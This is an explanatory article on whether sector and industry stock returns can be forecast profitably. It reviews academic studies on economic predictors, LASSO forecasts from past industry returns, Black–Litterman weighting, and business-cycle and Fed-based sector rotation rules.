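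The investor must also be allowed to borrow money and to sell short (sell borrowed shares to profit from a fall). If the signal in the example above followed a bell curve, the weight would exceed 100% in more than a third of months and be negative in about one month in twenty. Many retirement accounts and funds allow neither borrowing nor short selling. The calculation also leaves out trading costs.

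### What the forecast is worth after risk and costs

Part of the extra 2 points is payment for extra risk. The certainty-equivalent return removes that part. It is the safe return that the investor would accept in exchange for the risky one:

certainty-equivalent return = average return − ½ × risk aversion × variance

Without the signal, the investor in the example earns 5.33% a year above bills with a standard deviation of 13.3%, which gives a certainty-equivalent return of 5.33 − 1.5 × 1.78 = 2.67% above bills. With the signal, the investor earns 7.37% with a standard deviation of about 15.8%, which gives a certainty-equivalent return of 7.37 − 1.5 × 2.50 = 3.62%. The forecast therefore raises the certainty-equivalent return by 0.95 percentage points a year, less than half of the increase in average return. This gain is the highest yearly fee the investor should pay for the forecast.

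Trading costs can take most of that. If each month's signal were unrelated to the last, the investor would have to trade about 58% of the portfolio's value every month. At 0.1% of each dollar traded, this would cost 0.7% a year. A signal that changes slowly, such as a ratio of earnings to prices, needs far less trading. Campbell and Thompson limited the weight on stocks to between 0% and 150% in their tests and commonly found certainty-equivalent gains of about half a percentage point a year, before costs.

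Overconfidence can also eliminate the benefit of a forecast. If the investor believes that the expected return is twice its true value, the weight will also be twice the right size. The average return then doubles but the variance quadruples, so the certainty-equivalent return is zero and the investor would do just as well in Treasury bills.

A weak signal looks no better when an investor uses it to switch between two sectors. Suppose it predicts the difference between their monthly returns with an R² of 0.5%, and the difference is typically 3%. It would pick the better sector about 52.3% of the time, below the break-even rate of 53.3%. But it is right more often in months when the difference is large, so on average it would earn about 0.21% a month before costs, slightly more than the 0.2% cost of one switch.

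### Why accuracy and profit are only loosely linked

The most accurate forecast is not necessarily the most profitable, because profit also depends on position size, costs and risk. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why companies pay for professional forecasts when a naive model often does about as well by standard error measures. They calculated the profits that forecasts would have produced and found that these were only very weakly related to the usual error measures. Their explanation was that companies buy forecasts for profit, which those measures hardly capture.

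Cenesizoglu and Timmermann (2012), in *Do return prediction models add economic value?*, compared a large set of models that forecast both stock returns and their volatility. Very often, a model had larger squared errors than a constant forecast but still improved the portfolio of an investor who used it. More accurate models tended to be more valuable, but accuracy explained only a small part of the differences in value.

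A forecast can miss by a wide margin and still put the investor on the right side of the trade, as forecast A did in the three-day example. A model may also forecast volatility well but returns badly, and squared errors in returns measure only the return forecasts. So a poor error score does not prove that a forecast is useless. But because accuracy and profit are so loosely linked, some bad models will also make money by chance.

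### How many bets do eleven sectors offer?

An investor with a weak forecast can make up for it by using it many times. In 1989 Richard Grinold, a researcher in the investment industry, put this into a formula that he called the fundamental law of active management:

information ratio ≈ information coefficient × √(number of independent bets per year)

The information ratio is the average return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The information coefficient measures skill as the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. For bets with equal gains and losses, it equals twice the hit rate minus one, so a hit rate of 53.3% gives an information coefficient of about 0.07. An R² of 0.5% gives the same figure.

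With one independent bet a month, an information coefficient of 0.07 gives an information ratio of 0.07 × √12, or about 0.24. With eleven independent bets a month, one for each sector, the ratio rises to 0.07 × √132, or about 0.8, which is excellent for a professional manager. An investor who makes one timing decision a year would need an information coefficient of 0.8, equivalent to a hit rate of 90%, to match that ratio.

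Sector bets are far from independent, however. If a forecaster expects all eleven sectors to rise and the market crashes, all eleven bets fail together. When the profits on N equal bets all have the same correlation with each other, they are worth only

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, eleven bets are worth about 1.6, and the information ratio is about 0.3 instead of 0.8.

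Betting on some sectors against others removes the market's common movement, but sectors still move in groups. Utilities and makers of household staples tend to hold up together when investors are nervous. An investor who buys both and sells technology and carmakers is mostly making one bet, that investors will become nervous. Kraut, Michaud and Michaud (2005), in *The Information Ratio of Factor Based Alpha*, show that when returns over a benchmark come from bets on a few common factors, the information ratio has an upper limit however many shares the investor adds.

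More frequent forecasts don't necessarily help either. If a forecast depends on interest rates and favours banks for six months in a row, that is closer to one bet than to six. Restrictions on the portfolio reduce the result further, and CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, teaches a version of the law that includes a term for them.

### When better forecasts make worse portfolios

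When the mean-variance rule sets weights for many sectors, it uses all the forecasts and correlations at once. If two sectors usually move together and the forecast for one is slightly higher, the rule buys a lot of that sector and sells a lot of the other, so a small forecasting error can produce a large loss.

Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested how forecast accuracy affects trading results by mixing a small share of each month's actual future return, from 0% to 10%, into an average of past returns. When they used these forecasts to time the American market as a whole, a larger share consistently gave a higher Sharpe ratio. They then drew random sets of industries from a list of 49 and chose weights by mean-variance optimization. For sets of ten, the average monthly return rose from 1.4% with a 0% share to 12.3% with a 10% share, but the monthly standard deviation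 rose from 59% to 296%. The Sharpe ratio peaked at a 5% share and then fell. With thirty industries, the monthly standard deviation reached 805%.

Salcher and colleagues blame the wider spread of the forecasts, which led to more extreme weights. Their formula probably made this worse, because it rescales the weights to add up to 100%. When purchases and short sales nearly cancel out, rescaling enlarges every position, and when the total is negative, it reverses every position. An investor who could put the remainder in Treasury bills would not need to rescale.

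*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) reports more optimistic results. After allowing for trading costs and limits on the portfolio, it finds that investors with modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from mean-variance weights, and benefit more when they consider more assets. The two results suggest that optimization can turn forecasts into gains across many sectors, but only with some restraint on the weights.

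### Blending forecasts with market weights

The Black–Litterman method, which Fischer Black and Robert Litterman developed at Goldman Sachs around 1990, provides such restraint. It starts from the sectors' weights in the market rather than from forecasts, and works the mean-variance rule backwards to find the expected returns that would make those weights the best choice. An investor with no forecasts keeps the market weights.

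An investor who does have a forecast states it together with how uncertain it is. Suppose the market weights imply that banks will beat utilities by 1% over the next year, and a forecaster expects 5%. The blended expectation is

blended = implied + k × (forecast − implied)

k = variance of the implied figure ÷ (variance of the implied figure + variance of the forecast)

Each variance measures how far its figure is likely to be from the true expected return. If the forecast's variance is nine times that of the implied figure, k is 0.1 and the blended expected return is 1.4%.

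If the difference between the two sectors' returns has a standard deviation of 18% a year and risk aversion is 3, an investor who fully trusted the forecast would move 0.04 ÷ (3 × 0.18²), or 41% of the portfolio, from utilities to banks. With k at 0.1, the investor moves 4.1%. The other nine sectors keep their market weights, because the method also adjusts their expected returns to fit the new view. Utilities make up only a few percent of the American market, so moving 41% would require a large short sale, but an ordinary investor might be able to move 4.1%.

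The investor has to supply the forecast's variance because the method does not assess the forecast, so an overconfident investor will get weights that are too extreme here as well. A forecaster's out-of-sample record is the best available guide to the variance, and for most sector forecasts it would justify a small k.

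## Can economic data and past industry returns predict sector returns?

Economic data have a poor record of predicting the stock market as a whole. In 2008, Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal tested 14 popular predictors, including dividend yields, interest rates and inflation, on American data from 1927 to 2005. Many had fitted past returns well, but none beat the historical average out of sample. Welch, Goyal and Athanasse Zafirov later repeated the test on data up to 2021, adding 29 variables that other researchers had since proposed. Most of the variables failed, but a handful predicted returns reasonably well.

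Sector returns might be easier to predict than the return of the whole market, because the same news affects sectors differently. A rise in the oil price helps oil producers and hurts airlines, so it may be of little use for predicting the whole market but very useful for choosing which shares to hold. Researchers have looked for such patterns in economic data and in the past returns of other industries.

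### One predictor with opposite results

McMillan (2021), in *Forecasting Sector Stock Market Returns*, used eleven predictors from Welch and Goyal's data to forecast the monthly returns of ten American sectors between 1990 and 2018. In regressions over the whole period, most predictors were weak, but stock variance and the default return stood out. Stock variance measures how much share prices moved from day to day during the month. The default return is the return on long-term corporate bonds minus the return on government bonds, and it is high in months when investors become less worried that companies will fail to repay their debts. The default return was a significant predictor for all ten sectors.

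McMillan then simulated real forecasting by re-estimating the regressions each month from 1995 onwards, using all the data up to that point, and forecasting the next month. With all eleven predictors, the forecasts were worse than the historical average in every sector, and for financial companies the squared errors were 37% larger. With the default return as the only predictor, out-of-sample R² was positive in eight of the ten sectors and reached 14.2% for industrial companies.

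These R² values are very large for monthly returns, where 0.5% is good, although McMillan describes them as small. Campbell and Thompson's advice to be suspicious of regressions with a large R² applies here.

The largest comparable study, Bessler and Wolff's *Portfolio Optimization with Sector Return Prediction Models* (2024), found nothing similar. It forecast returns for six American sectors from 1989 to 2013 and also updated its regressions every month. The table shows the out-of-sample R² of the default return for the four sectors that match most closely between the two studies.

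| Sector | McMillan, 1995–2018 | Bessler and Wolff, 1989–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Financials | 8.8% | −2.0% |
| Health care | 5.9% | −1.6% |
| Technology | 8.6% | −1.2% |

The two test periods share 19 years, including the crash of 2008, so different years are unlikely to explain the gap. It might come from a mismatch between the dates of the predictor and the dates of the returns. In Bessler and Wolff's data, the default return has a correlation of 0.25 with the market's return in the same month, which corresponds to an R² of about 6%. Its R² for the following month's return is only 1.3%, even in-sample. McMillan's figures look more like the same-month relationship.

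Such a mismatch can easily happen by accident. McMillan took the sector returns from Datastream, a financial database that usually gives monthly prices as of the first day of the month. The change from 1 January to 1 February is then labelled "February", although it happened in January. A researcher who uses January's bond returns to predict these "February" share returns is comparing returns from the same month. McMillan does not state which day's prices the study used, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is right, the forecasts suffer from look-ahead bias.

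McMillan also tested a rotation rule that held only the sector with the highest forecast. Using the default return, the rule earned 1.16% a month, against 0.65% for the S&P 500, but its monthly standard deviation was 6.8%, against 4.3% for the index. Its monthly Sharpe ratio was only slightly higher, at 0.17 compared with 0.15. Buying the top sector and selling the bottom one short did better, with an alpha of 1.7% a month.

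Every sector's forecast depended on the same default return, so the ranking depended mainly on how strongly each sector had reacted to it in the past. Technology had the highest forecast in 162 of the 288 months, and utilities the lowest in 150. An investor who followed the rule would mostly have switched between volatile shares when the default return was high and safer shares when it was low.

Another problem is that McMillan picked the default return and stock variance because they worked best over the whole period, then tested them on most of the same years. He acknowledges that this could count as data mining. An investor in 1995 would have had no reason to choose those two from the eleven predictors.

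### Nineteen predictors for six sectors

Bessler and Wolff used more predictors than McMillan did and followed a more careful procedure. Their 19 predictors included interest rates, economic indicators such as new unemployment claims, and signals from past prices, such as whether a sector's price was above its twelve-month average. They allowed for publication delays by using economic figures that were two or three months old.

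No single predictor explained more than 2.73% of the variation in any sector's monthly returns, even in-sample. Out-of-sample, the forecast was less accurate than the historical average in 67 of the 114 combinations of predictor and sector. Neither inflation nor the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates beat the historical average in any of the six sectors.

The best predictor was the Chicago Fed National Activity Index, which summarises 85 monthly indicators of the American economy. It had a positive R² in every sector, from 0.01% for health care to 3.2% for financials. However, investors could not have used it for the first twelve years of the test, because the Chicago Fed began publishing it only in 2001 and calculated the earlier values afterwards. The Chicago Fed also revises the index as new data arrive, so today's figure for March 2008 is not the one investors saw at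 the time. Using figures from three months earlier allows for the delay in publication but does not remove the effect of these revisions.

The trade-weighted dollar, which measures the dollar's value against other major currencies, has less of this problem. It had a positive R² in five of the six sectors, up to 2.8% for oil and gas. When the dollar rose, returns in the following month tended to be lower.

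Combining the predictors helped, but only with the right method. An ordinary regression on all 19 was worse than the historical average in every sector, and its squared errors for financials were 10% larger. Bessler and Wolff had more success with two other methods:

- **Forecast combination** makes one forecast from each predictor and averages them, with more weight on those that have been accurate. Its R² was positive in all six sectors, between 0.2% and 1.0%.
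- **The target-relevant factor** merges all the predictors into a single index for each sector, with more weight on those that have moved most closely with the sector's later returns. Its R² was between 0.9% and 3.4% in five sectors, but −5.5% in health care.

Averaging works because the mistakes of individual forecasts partly cancel out. The combined forecasts also stay close to the historical average, which limits their errors. Health care was the hardest sector to predict with almost every method, and oil and gas was one of the easiest. *How Predictable are Components of the Aggregate Market Portfolio?*, an earlier paper by Rapach, Strauss and co-authors, also found large differences between industries.

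### Better forecasts or less risk?

Bessler and Wolff then used the forecasts in the Black–Litterman method to divide money among the six sectors and Treasury bills each month. They started from an equal split across sectors instead of market weights, estimated the reliability of each forecast from its errors over the previous five years, and set risk aversion at 5.

Bessler and Wolff report large gains in certainty-equivalent return compared with holding the market. This return is the average return minus 2.5 times the variance, so we can split each gain into a part from earning more and a part from taking less risk. The last two columns below show these parts, which we calculated from the reported returns and standard deviations. All figures are per year, and the gains are in percentage points.

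| Forecast used | Return | Standard deviation | Total gain | From higher return | From lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (market index) | 10.4% | 15.1% | – | – | – |
| Historical average | 12.3% | 12.4% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary regression | 16.7% | 16.8% | 5.0 | 6.3 | −1.3 |
| Forecast combination | 12.8% | 11.9% | 4.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Target-relevant factor | 16.9% | 12.3% | 8.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 |

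The row for the historical average matters most. Even with this naive forecast, the portfolio gained 3.8 points over the market by spreading money evenly, holding some Treasury bills and favouring sectors with good long-run records relative to their risk. The forecast combination added only 0.8 points to that. Comparing the combination with the market alone would therefore make the forecasts' contribution look nearly six times as large as it was.

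The target-relevant factor added much more, 4.6 points, mostly through higher returns. But this gain came disproportionately from the 18 months from February 2008 to July 2009, when the factor's portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 and the portfolio based on historical averages had −0.94. In the ten years from May 1991 to April 2001, the two ratios were much closer, at 1.27 and 1.16. The forecasts therefore helped investors mainly to cut losses or profit from falling prices in one crisis. That is valuable, but a single crisis is weak evidence that the forecasts will work in the next one.

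The portfolio also moved much less with the market than the market index itself, with a beta of 0.60, compared with 0.83 for the portfolio based on historical averages. An investor could have achieved a beta of 0.60 by holding 60% in an index fund and the rest in bills. But the target-relevant factor also had an alpha of about 0.8% a month after Bessler and Wolff allowed for the market and six other standard risk factors.

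The results depended heavily on the Black–Litterman method. With plain mean-variance weights, the same forecasts gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.31, below the market's 0.46. When Bessler and Wolff banned short selling, which rules out the most extreme positions, the ratio rose to 0.92.

Trading costs would not have erased most of the gains. Bessler and Wolff calculate a break-even trading cost of 1.19% for the target-relevant factor, which had an annual turnover of about seven times the portfolio's value. In an earlier draft, *Portfolio Optimization with Industry Return Prediction Models*, they cite an estimate of 0.07% for institutions trading sector ETFs and about 0.4% for trading shares of individual large companies.

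Yet these break-even costs use the market as the benchmark, so they also include gains that the naive portfolio, based on historical averages, made without the forecasts. The ordinary regression had a break-even cost of 0.22% against the market. It gained 1.2 points more than the naive portfolio with about 20 extra units of turnover, so its break-even cost against that portfolio was only about 0.06%. The target-relevant factor still passes this stricter test, with a break-even cost of about 0.9%.

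### Do industries lead the whole market?

Economic indicators are public and widely watched. If news spreads slowly between industries, as in the example of oil companies and chemicals makers, an industry's share prices might be a better source of information than these indicators. Hong, Torous and Valkanov (2002) extended this idea to the entire market in *Do Industries Lead the Stock Market?* They argued that the returns of individual industries can predict the market because investors who trade the market index are slow to notice news from industries such as commercial property.

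One study tested 34 industries with monthly data from 1972 to 2001. The returns of thirteen industries significantly predicted the market's return one month later, even after controlling for other known predictors. Good months for retail and commercial property companies preceded good months for the market. Good months for metal and oil companies preceded bad ones, which makes economic sense because high metal and oil prices raise costs for other industries.

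Two more results supported the theory. Industries that predicted the market also tended to predict industrial production. The market predicted returns in only five of the 34 industries, as expected if most investors already follow the market closely.

The predicted effects were large. An unusually good month for retail shares (two standard deviations above normal) was associated with a market return about two percentage points higher the next month. But retail shares rarely rise that much without the rest of the market.

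The paper appeared in a leading journal in 2007, and its finding became well known. In 2015 the economist Yiuman Tse re-examined it with 48 industries and found that only one to seven of them significantly predicted the market, depending on the test. Chance alone would produce about that many, because even if no industry had any predictive power, two or three would pass a test at the usual 5% level and about five at the 10% level.

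The evidence also became weaker after revisions to the industry return data. Most of this research uses the online library of the economist Kenneth French, who sorts American companies into industries and calculates the return of each group. Past returns in the library change when the underlying database corrects a price or assigns a company to a different industry, so a researcher who downloads retail returns for 1972 to 2001 today may get slightly different numbers from one who did so in 2002. A real relationship should survive such small changes, but they may be enough to make a barely significant result insignificant.

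The re-examination removes most of the support for using individual industries to decide when to leave the stock market, but it does not refute the idea that news spreads slowly. There is better evidence that past industry returns can help an investor choose between industries.

### Forecasting each industry from last month's returns

In *Industry return predictability* (2019), Rapach, Strauss and colleagues used the returns of 30 industries in one month to forecast each industry's return in the next. With 30 predictors, many of which move together, an ordinary regression would fit past returns well by picking up accidental patterns, and then forecast badly.

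The researchers used the LASSO, a kind of regression that drops weak predictors. An ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. The LASSO instead minimises

sum of squared errors + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₃₀|)

where b₁ to b₃₀ are the coefficients and λ sets how heavily the method penalises large ones. A predictor must reduce the errors by enough to pay for its penalty. Suppose the predictors are unrelated to each other and the penalty takes 0.05 off each coefficient. Then a coefficient of 0.12 becomes 0.07, and one of 0.03 becomes exactly zero, which removes that predictor from the model. With a larger λ, fewer predictors survive. Researchers usually choose λ by testing which value forecasts best on parts of the data that they held back.

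The LASSO's penalty also shrinks the coefficients of useful predictors. Rapach and colleagues corrected for this by running an ordinary regression on only the predictors the LASSO selected. The *Internet Appendix for "Industry Return Predictability"* (2019) gives the results for 1960 to 2016. The method selected the previous month's return on financial companies as a predictor for 19 of the 30 industries, always with a positive coefficient. It selected the previous month's return on oil companies for 13, always with a negative coefficient.

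For construction, the coefficient on financial companies was 0.15. If financial shares beat Treasury bills by 10% this month, the forecast for construction shares next month is 1.5 percentage points higher, if nothing else changes. An earlier draft explains why such links are plausible. When banks do well, they lend more readily, which helps the companies that borrow from them. Oil companies often do well because the oil price has risen, which reduces their customers' profits.

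*Industry Interdependencies and Cross-Industry Return Predictability*, the same 2015 draft by Rapach, Strauss and colleagues, reports two further checks. First, the researchers measured how important each of 20 industries is as a supplier to the rest of the economy. The LASSO selected more important suppliers as predictors more often, and importance explained 27% of the differences in how often industries were selected. Second, they added dividend yields and interest rates to the model to see whether industry returns were only tracking changes in risk. The coefficients on industry returns hardly changed.

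The in-sample fit is still suspiciously good. For carmakers the R² was 6.1%, and by Campbell and Thompson's formula, an investor who used forecasts that accurate would earn about 15 times the average excess return they would earn without them.

The more convincing test was out-of-sample. Every month from 1970 to 2016, the researchers ranked the 30 industries by their forecasts, using only earlier returns. They then bought the top six and sold the bottom six short, in equal amounts. The results were:

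| Forecast used | Alpha per year, first risk model | Alpha per year, second risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | −1.8% | −2.9% |
| Ordinary regression | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| LASSO selection | 8.8% | 8.0% |

The first risk model adjusts for the market, company size, value (cheap versus expensive shares) and momentum (the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well). The second replaces value and momentum with two factors based on companies' investment and profits. Even the ordinary regression did well, so the LASSO accounts for only part of the result. Past industry returns seem to help predict which industries will do better than others, and the LASSO uses them more effectively than the ordinary regression does.

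The portfolio bought and sold short equal amounts, and its market beta was only −0.13, so these gains did not come from holding less of the market, unlike some of the gains in Bessler and Wolff's portfolios. The portfolio earned 21.8% a year in recessions and 4.6% in expansions. Recessions covered about 15% of the months but produced almost half of the total return. An investor who started in 2010 would have waited until at least 2020 for the next recession.

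The 2015 draft reported a higher alpha of 11.3% a year, but it used a different version of the method, the adaptive LASSO, which penalises a predictor less if an ordinary regression gives it a large coefficient. Its test also covered a different period, 1985 to 2014, and traded only the top and bottom three industries. Because these details all changed, the drop from 11% to 8% can't be attributed to any one of them, but it does show how much an alpha can depend on a researcher's reasonable choices.

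Neither alpha includes trading costs, which could be large because the strategy relies on last month's returns, which are new each month. An investor who replaced half of all positions each month would trade about $24 a year for every $1 held long and $1 held short. An alpha of 8% would then disappear if trading cost about 0.33% of the amount traded. Short selling adds costs, and for most of the period an investor could not buy a fund for each of the 30 industries.

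The LASSO did less well with economic data. Bessler and Wolff applied it to their 19 predictors and got a positive R² in three of six sectors. The resulting portfolio had a certainty-equivalent return 5.6 points above the market's, but more than half of that gain came from lower risk. When they repeated the test with 17 industries, the LASSO portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.67, below the 0.78 of a portfolio based on historical averages.

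### Other markets and newer studies

Evidence from China supports the idea that industry returns predict each other. Ellington, Stamatogiannis and Zheng (2022) applied the LASSO to industries on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges, where individual investors do much of the trading and news may spread more slowly. Past returns in oil, telecommunications and finance predicted returns in other industries, and the LASSO forecasts beat various benchmarks out-of-sample. Oil and finance also stood out in the American data, which makes it less likely that the American result was a coincidence.

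In *Industry return prediction via interpretable deep learning* (2025), Zografopoulos, Iannino and colleagues combined the idea of the LASSO with a neural network to forecast the returns of American industries. They report that their forecasts were more accurate than simpler models' and that portfolios of industry ETFs based on these forecasts earned significant alphas after trading costs. The most useful predictors were valuation ratios, which compare share prices with company figures such as earnings, followed by past industry returns.

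Bessler and Wolff found little predictive power in dividend yields and earnings-to-price ratios, which seems to contradict this, but they used the monthly change in each ratio instead of its level. Dividends and earnings change slowly, so the monthly change in either ratio mostly reflects last month's price movement in reverse. Their result is therefore weak evidence on whether cheap sectors later do better than expensive ones.

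Results were less encouraging for the sector funds that most investors would use. Paulino's thesis, *Forecasting S&P 500 Sector ETFs Returns*, used the LASSO and two methods based on decision trees to forecast the eleven American sectors from market, sentiment, currency and economic data. The forecasts had limited predictive power overall, and strategies based on them improved modestly on the benchmark only in certain market conditions.

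One reason may be that eleven sectors are too broad to show the links between industries. Consumer Discretionary contains carmakers, clothing companies and hotels, which react differently to news from banks or oil companies. A forecaster who expects carmakers to do well and hotels to do badly would gain little from a fund that holds both.

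## Do business-cycle and momentum rules for choosing sectors work?

Many investors who rotate between sectors follow a simple rule instead of a statistical forecast. Business-cycle rules choose sectors by the state of the economy, and momentum rules choose sectors whose shares have recently done well. Investment guides have promoted business-cycle rules for decades, but most of the better evidence is about momentum rules.

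### Which sectors should lead in each stage

The best-known business-cycle rule comes from a 1996 guide to sector investing by Sam Stovall of Standard & Poor's. Stovall divides each economic expansion into three equal stages and each recession into two, and names the sectors that should do best in each stage.

| Stage | Sectors that should lead | The usual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early expansion | Technology, transportation | Companies start investing and shipping goods again |
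| Middle expansion | Basic materials, capital goods, services | Busy factories order materials and machines |
| Late expansion | Consumer staples, health care, energy | Fuel is expensive and investors grow cautious |
| Early recession | Utilities, telephone companies | Households keep paying these bills |
| Late recession | Consumer cyclicals (cars, shops, hotels), financials | Falling interest rates revive borrowing and spending |

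The reasoning about company profits is sensible, but it is public, so share prices may already reflect it. The rule can work only if its followers recognise the next stage before other investors do, or if other investors are slow to act on what they know.

### A test that assumed perfect foresight

Molchanov and Stangl, in *The myth of business cycle sector rotation* (2023), assumed that the investor always knows exactly when a stage begins, which removed the first difficulty. They assigned each of 48 American industries from Kenneth French's library to one of Stovall's stages, leaving out the catch-all group "other". Their simulated investor held equal amounts of the industries that should lead, and switched at every turning point from January 1948 to May 2022.

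Most of the turning points come from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which dates American recessions. Molchanov and Stangl count 15 business cycles, but three of the recessions are European crises between 2010 and 2016, when the American economy kept growing. Those three account for 38 of the 162 recession months. Molchanov and Stangl report that their findings hold without them.

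The table shows average monthly returns in each stage.

| Stage | Industries that should lead | Whole market |
|---|---|---|
| Early expansion | 1.52% | 1.57% |
| Middle expansion | 1.03% | 1.08% |
| Late expansion | 0.80% | 0.53% |
| Early recession | −0.62% | −1.55% |
| Late recession | 2.21% | 1.94% |

Over the whole period, rotation earned 1.05% a month and the market 0.89%, a difference of 0.16 points a month, or about 1.9% a year, before costs. An investor with the same foresight could have done slightly better with much less effort by holding the whole market and moving to Treasury bills in early recessions. That rule beat the market by 0.18 points a month and was less volatile than the market, while rotation was more volatile.

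The table shows why leaving the market worked better. In early recessions the rotation rule chose well, because utilities and telephone companies lost much less than other shares, but investors who held bills avoided losses altogether.

Trading costs widen the gap between rotation and market timing. Molchanov and Stangl estimate that each of the 75 switches between groups of industries cost 0.75%, which reduces rotation's advantage over the market to 0.09 percentage points a month. The market timer traded less often and paid less each time. After costs, $1 invested in 1948 grew to about $1,210 in the market, $2,140 with rotation and $5,795 with market timing. From 2008, however, $1 grew to only $2.31 with rotation, compared with $3.09 in the market, even though the investor still knew every turning point in advance.

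Molchanov and Stangl report a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.21 for both rotation and the market. These figures match the average return divided by its standard deviation, without first subtracting the Treasury bill return. If bills paid about 4% a year, the correct ratios would be roughly 0.14 for rotation and 0.13 for the market, so they would still be nearly equal.

Of the 48 individual industries, 36 beat the market in the stage when they were expected to, but only four did so by a statistically significant margin. Computers, software and measuring instruments, which make up half of the group expected to lead in early expansions, lagged the market significantly. Software trailed it by 1.6 percentage points a month.

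The guide looks better for late expansions. After adjustment for the market, company size, value and momentum, seven industries had significantly positive alphas in their expected stage, and five of them were late-expansion industries (food, beer and liquor, tobacco, medical equipment and drugs). However, some of these industries did well overall. Tobacco shares earned 1.10% a month over the whole 74 years with a beta of only 0.63, so investors may not have needed to time them.

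The size of the gain also depends on details of the test. An earlier draft, *The Myth of Sector Rotation*, put the advantage at 0.11 points a month for rotation and 0.15 for market timing, with the same ranking.

### Would a different assignment of sectors do better?

Stovall's guide is only one way to match sectors with stages, so Molchanov and Stangl tried many others. With 11 broad sectors instead of 48 industries, rotation earned 0.98% a month. When they defined the stages by the Chicago Fed National Activity Index instead of NBER dates, rotation earned 0.75% a month, less than the market.

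They then tested every possible rule of a simpler kind. Each of the 11 sectors goes into either an expansion group or a recession group, and the investor holds whichever group fits the current phase. There are 2,046 such rules (2¹¹, minus the two that leave one group empty). On average they earned 0.86% a month, slightly less than the market. Before costs, 529 of them beat the market, but only 17 did after costs.

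With so many rules and so few recessions, the success of a handful is weak evidence that they will work in the next recession. A guide based on one of those 17 rules would still look convincing, because it would be easy to find an economic story to fit it.

Sectors might also lead each other in a regular order that does not match the official stages. To test this, Molchanov and Stangl checked whether each sector's return relative to the market predicted every other sector's between one and 24 months later. Of the 2,640 statistics, 6% were significantly positive and 5% significantly negative, when chance alone would produce 5% of each. Most of the significant results were for a gap of one month. That fits Rapach and colleagues' finding that industry returns help predict other industries' returns the following month, but it does not support a slow rotation over several years.

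These tests are strong evidence against rules based on official recession dates, particularly since real investors learn those dates only months later. They provide less evidence about rules that use other signals. Molchanov and Stangl acknowledge this, and cite Rapach and colleagues' work as an example of successful industry rotation.

### Following the Federal Reserve

Investors learn about interest rate changes on the day they happen, whereas recession dates are announced late, so a rule based on interest rates avoids that delay. *Sector Rotation and Monetary Conditions*, a 2008 paper by Mitchell Conover and three co-authors, tested a rule that follows the discount rate, the rate at which the Federal Reserve lends to banks. When the Fed starts lowering the rate, the investor holds six cyclical sectors, including technology, financials and cyclical consumer goods. When the Fed starts raising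 it, the investor moves to four defensive sectors, including utilities and resources.

Steve LeCompte, who reviews investment research, reports in *Sector Rotation Based on Monetary Policy* that, before costs, the rule beat the American market by 3.78% a year from 1973 to 2005 and an equal split across all ten sectors by 3.49%. It worked about equally well in both halves of the period. Robert Johnson, a co-author of the study, concluded in InvestmentNews' *Investors advised to monitor Fed discount-rate decisions* that investors would do well to change their sector holdings as Fed policy changes.

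The gain is larger than the one Molchanov and Stangl found, and trading costs should be low because the Fed changed direction only 14 times in 33 years. But so few changes also mean that the result rests on very few independent bets, about seven in each half. Some of the gain probably comes from forecasting the whole market. Every sector earned more when the Fed was lowering rates, by 18 percentage points a year for cyclical sectors and 4.4 for defensive ones. The rule therefore moved into safer shares when the whole market tended to do badly, so it should be compared with moving to Treasury bills at the same times.

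A broader study did not confirm the result. Doeswijk and van Vliet (2011), in *Global Tactical Sector Allocation*, tested seven signals on ten global sectors from 1970 to 2008 and found that Fed policy did not predict which sectors would do better. The two studies cover nearly the same years. The results may differ because American interest rates matter less to foreign companies, but a result based on 14 policy changes could also depend on how the researchers defined the sectors.

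### Letting past cycles choose the industries

Chava, Hsu and Zeng (2016), in *Does History Repeat Itself?*, found a much larger gain with a rule that uses the state of the economy but no fixed list of sectors. Its signal is the output gap, the distance of industrial production from its long-run trend. Each December, they checked whether the November gap was positive or negative and calculated each industry's Sharpe ratio over all earlier years with the same sign. They then bought the top tenth of industries and sold the bottom tenth short for the coming year.

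Unlike Stovall's rule, this one needs only data available in December, updates its list of industries as new evidence arrives, and also bets against the worst industries. When production was below its trend, the rule most often bought food, drug, retail and household-goods companies and sold construction, steel and real estate. When production was above its trend, the rule bought construction instead of selling it.

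From 1985 to 2014 the rule earned an average of 8.45% a year, with an alpha of 11.91% after adjusting for the market, company size and value. It replaced only about a fifth of the industries on each side each year, so trading costs would have been low. A ranking based on all earlier years, regardless of the output gap, earned only about 2.5% a year.

To check whether luck could explain the result, Chava and colleagues drew 100,000 random sequences of good and bad years. Only about 0.2% of these gave a better return than the output gap. They also tried ten financial variables, such as dividend yields and interest rate gaps, as alternative signals. Only one, a measure of how many new shares companies issue, produced significantly positive returns in both versions they tested. Its returns were about half those of the output gap.

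Most of these variables failed, which is a reason for some caution because several of them also follow the business cycle. Still, the chance that the best of eleven random sequences would do as well as the output gap is only about 2%. That calculation does not account for the researchers' other choices, such as using only industries with more than 30 companies. When they included all 40 industries, the alphas from different risk models fell from 9–14% to 7–11%.

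Ordinary investors would have captured less than half of the alpha, because most of it came from selling the bad industries short. The signal can also be slow. The output gap was still positive at the end of 2007, so an investor following it held the industries that had done best in good times throughout the 2008 crash.

Chava and colleagues suggest that investors underestimate how the business cycle affects profits. Companies in the industries the study's strategy bought later had faster sales growth, and analysts' profit forecasts for them were too low. This is a more plausible source of profit than Stovall's guide, because investors are more likely to overlook a detailed pattern in past data than a table published in a book.

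### Industry momentum

Investors who follow momentum rules buy whatever has recently gone up, regardless of the state of the economy. Moskowitz and Grinblatt (1999), in *Do Industries Explain Momentum?*, showed that industries have momentum, and that it explains much of the momentum in individual shares. A share that has risen a lot often belongs to an industry that has risen a lot, and buying past winners was much less profitable after they adjusted for this.

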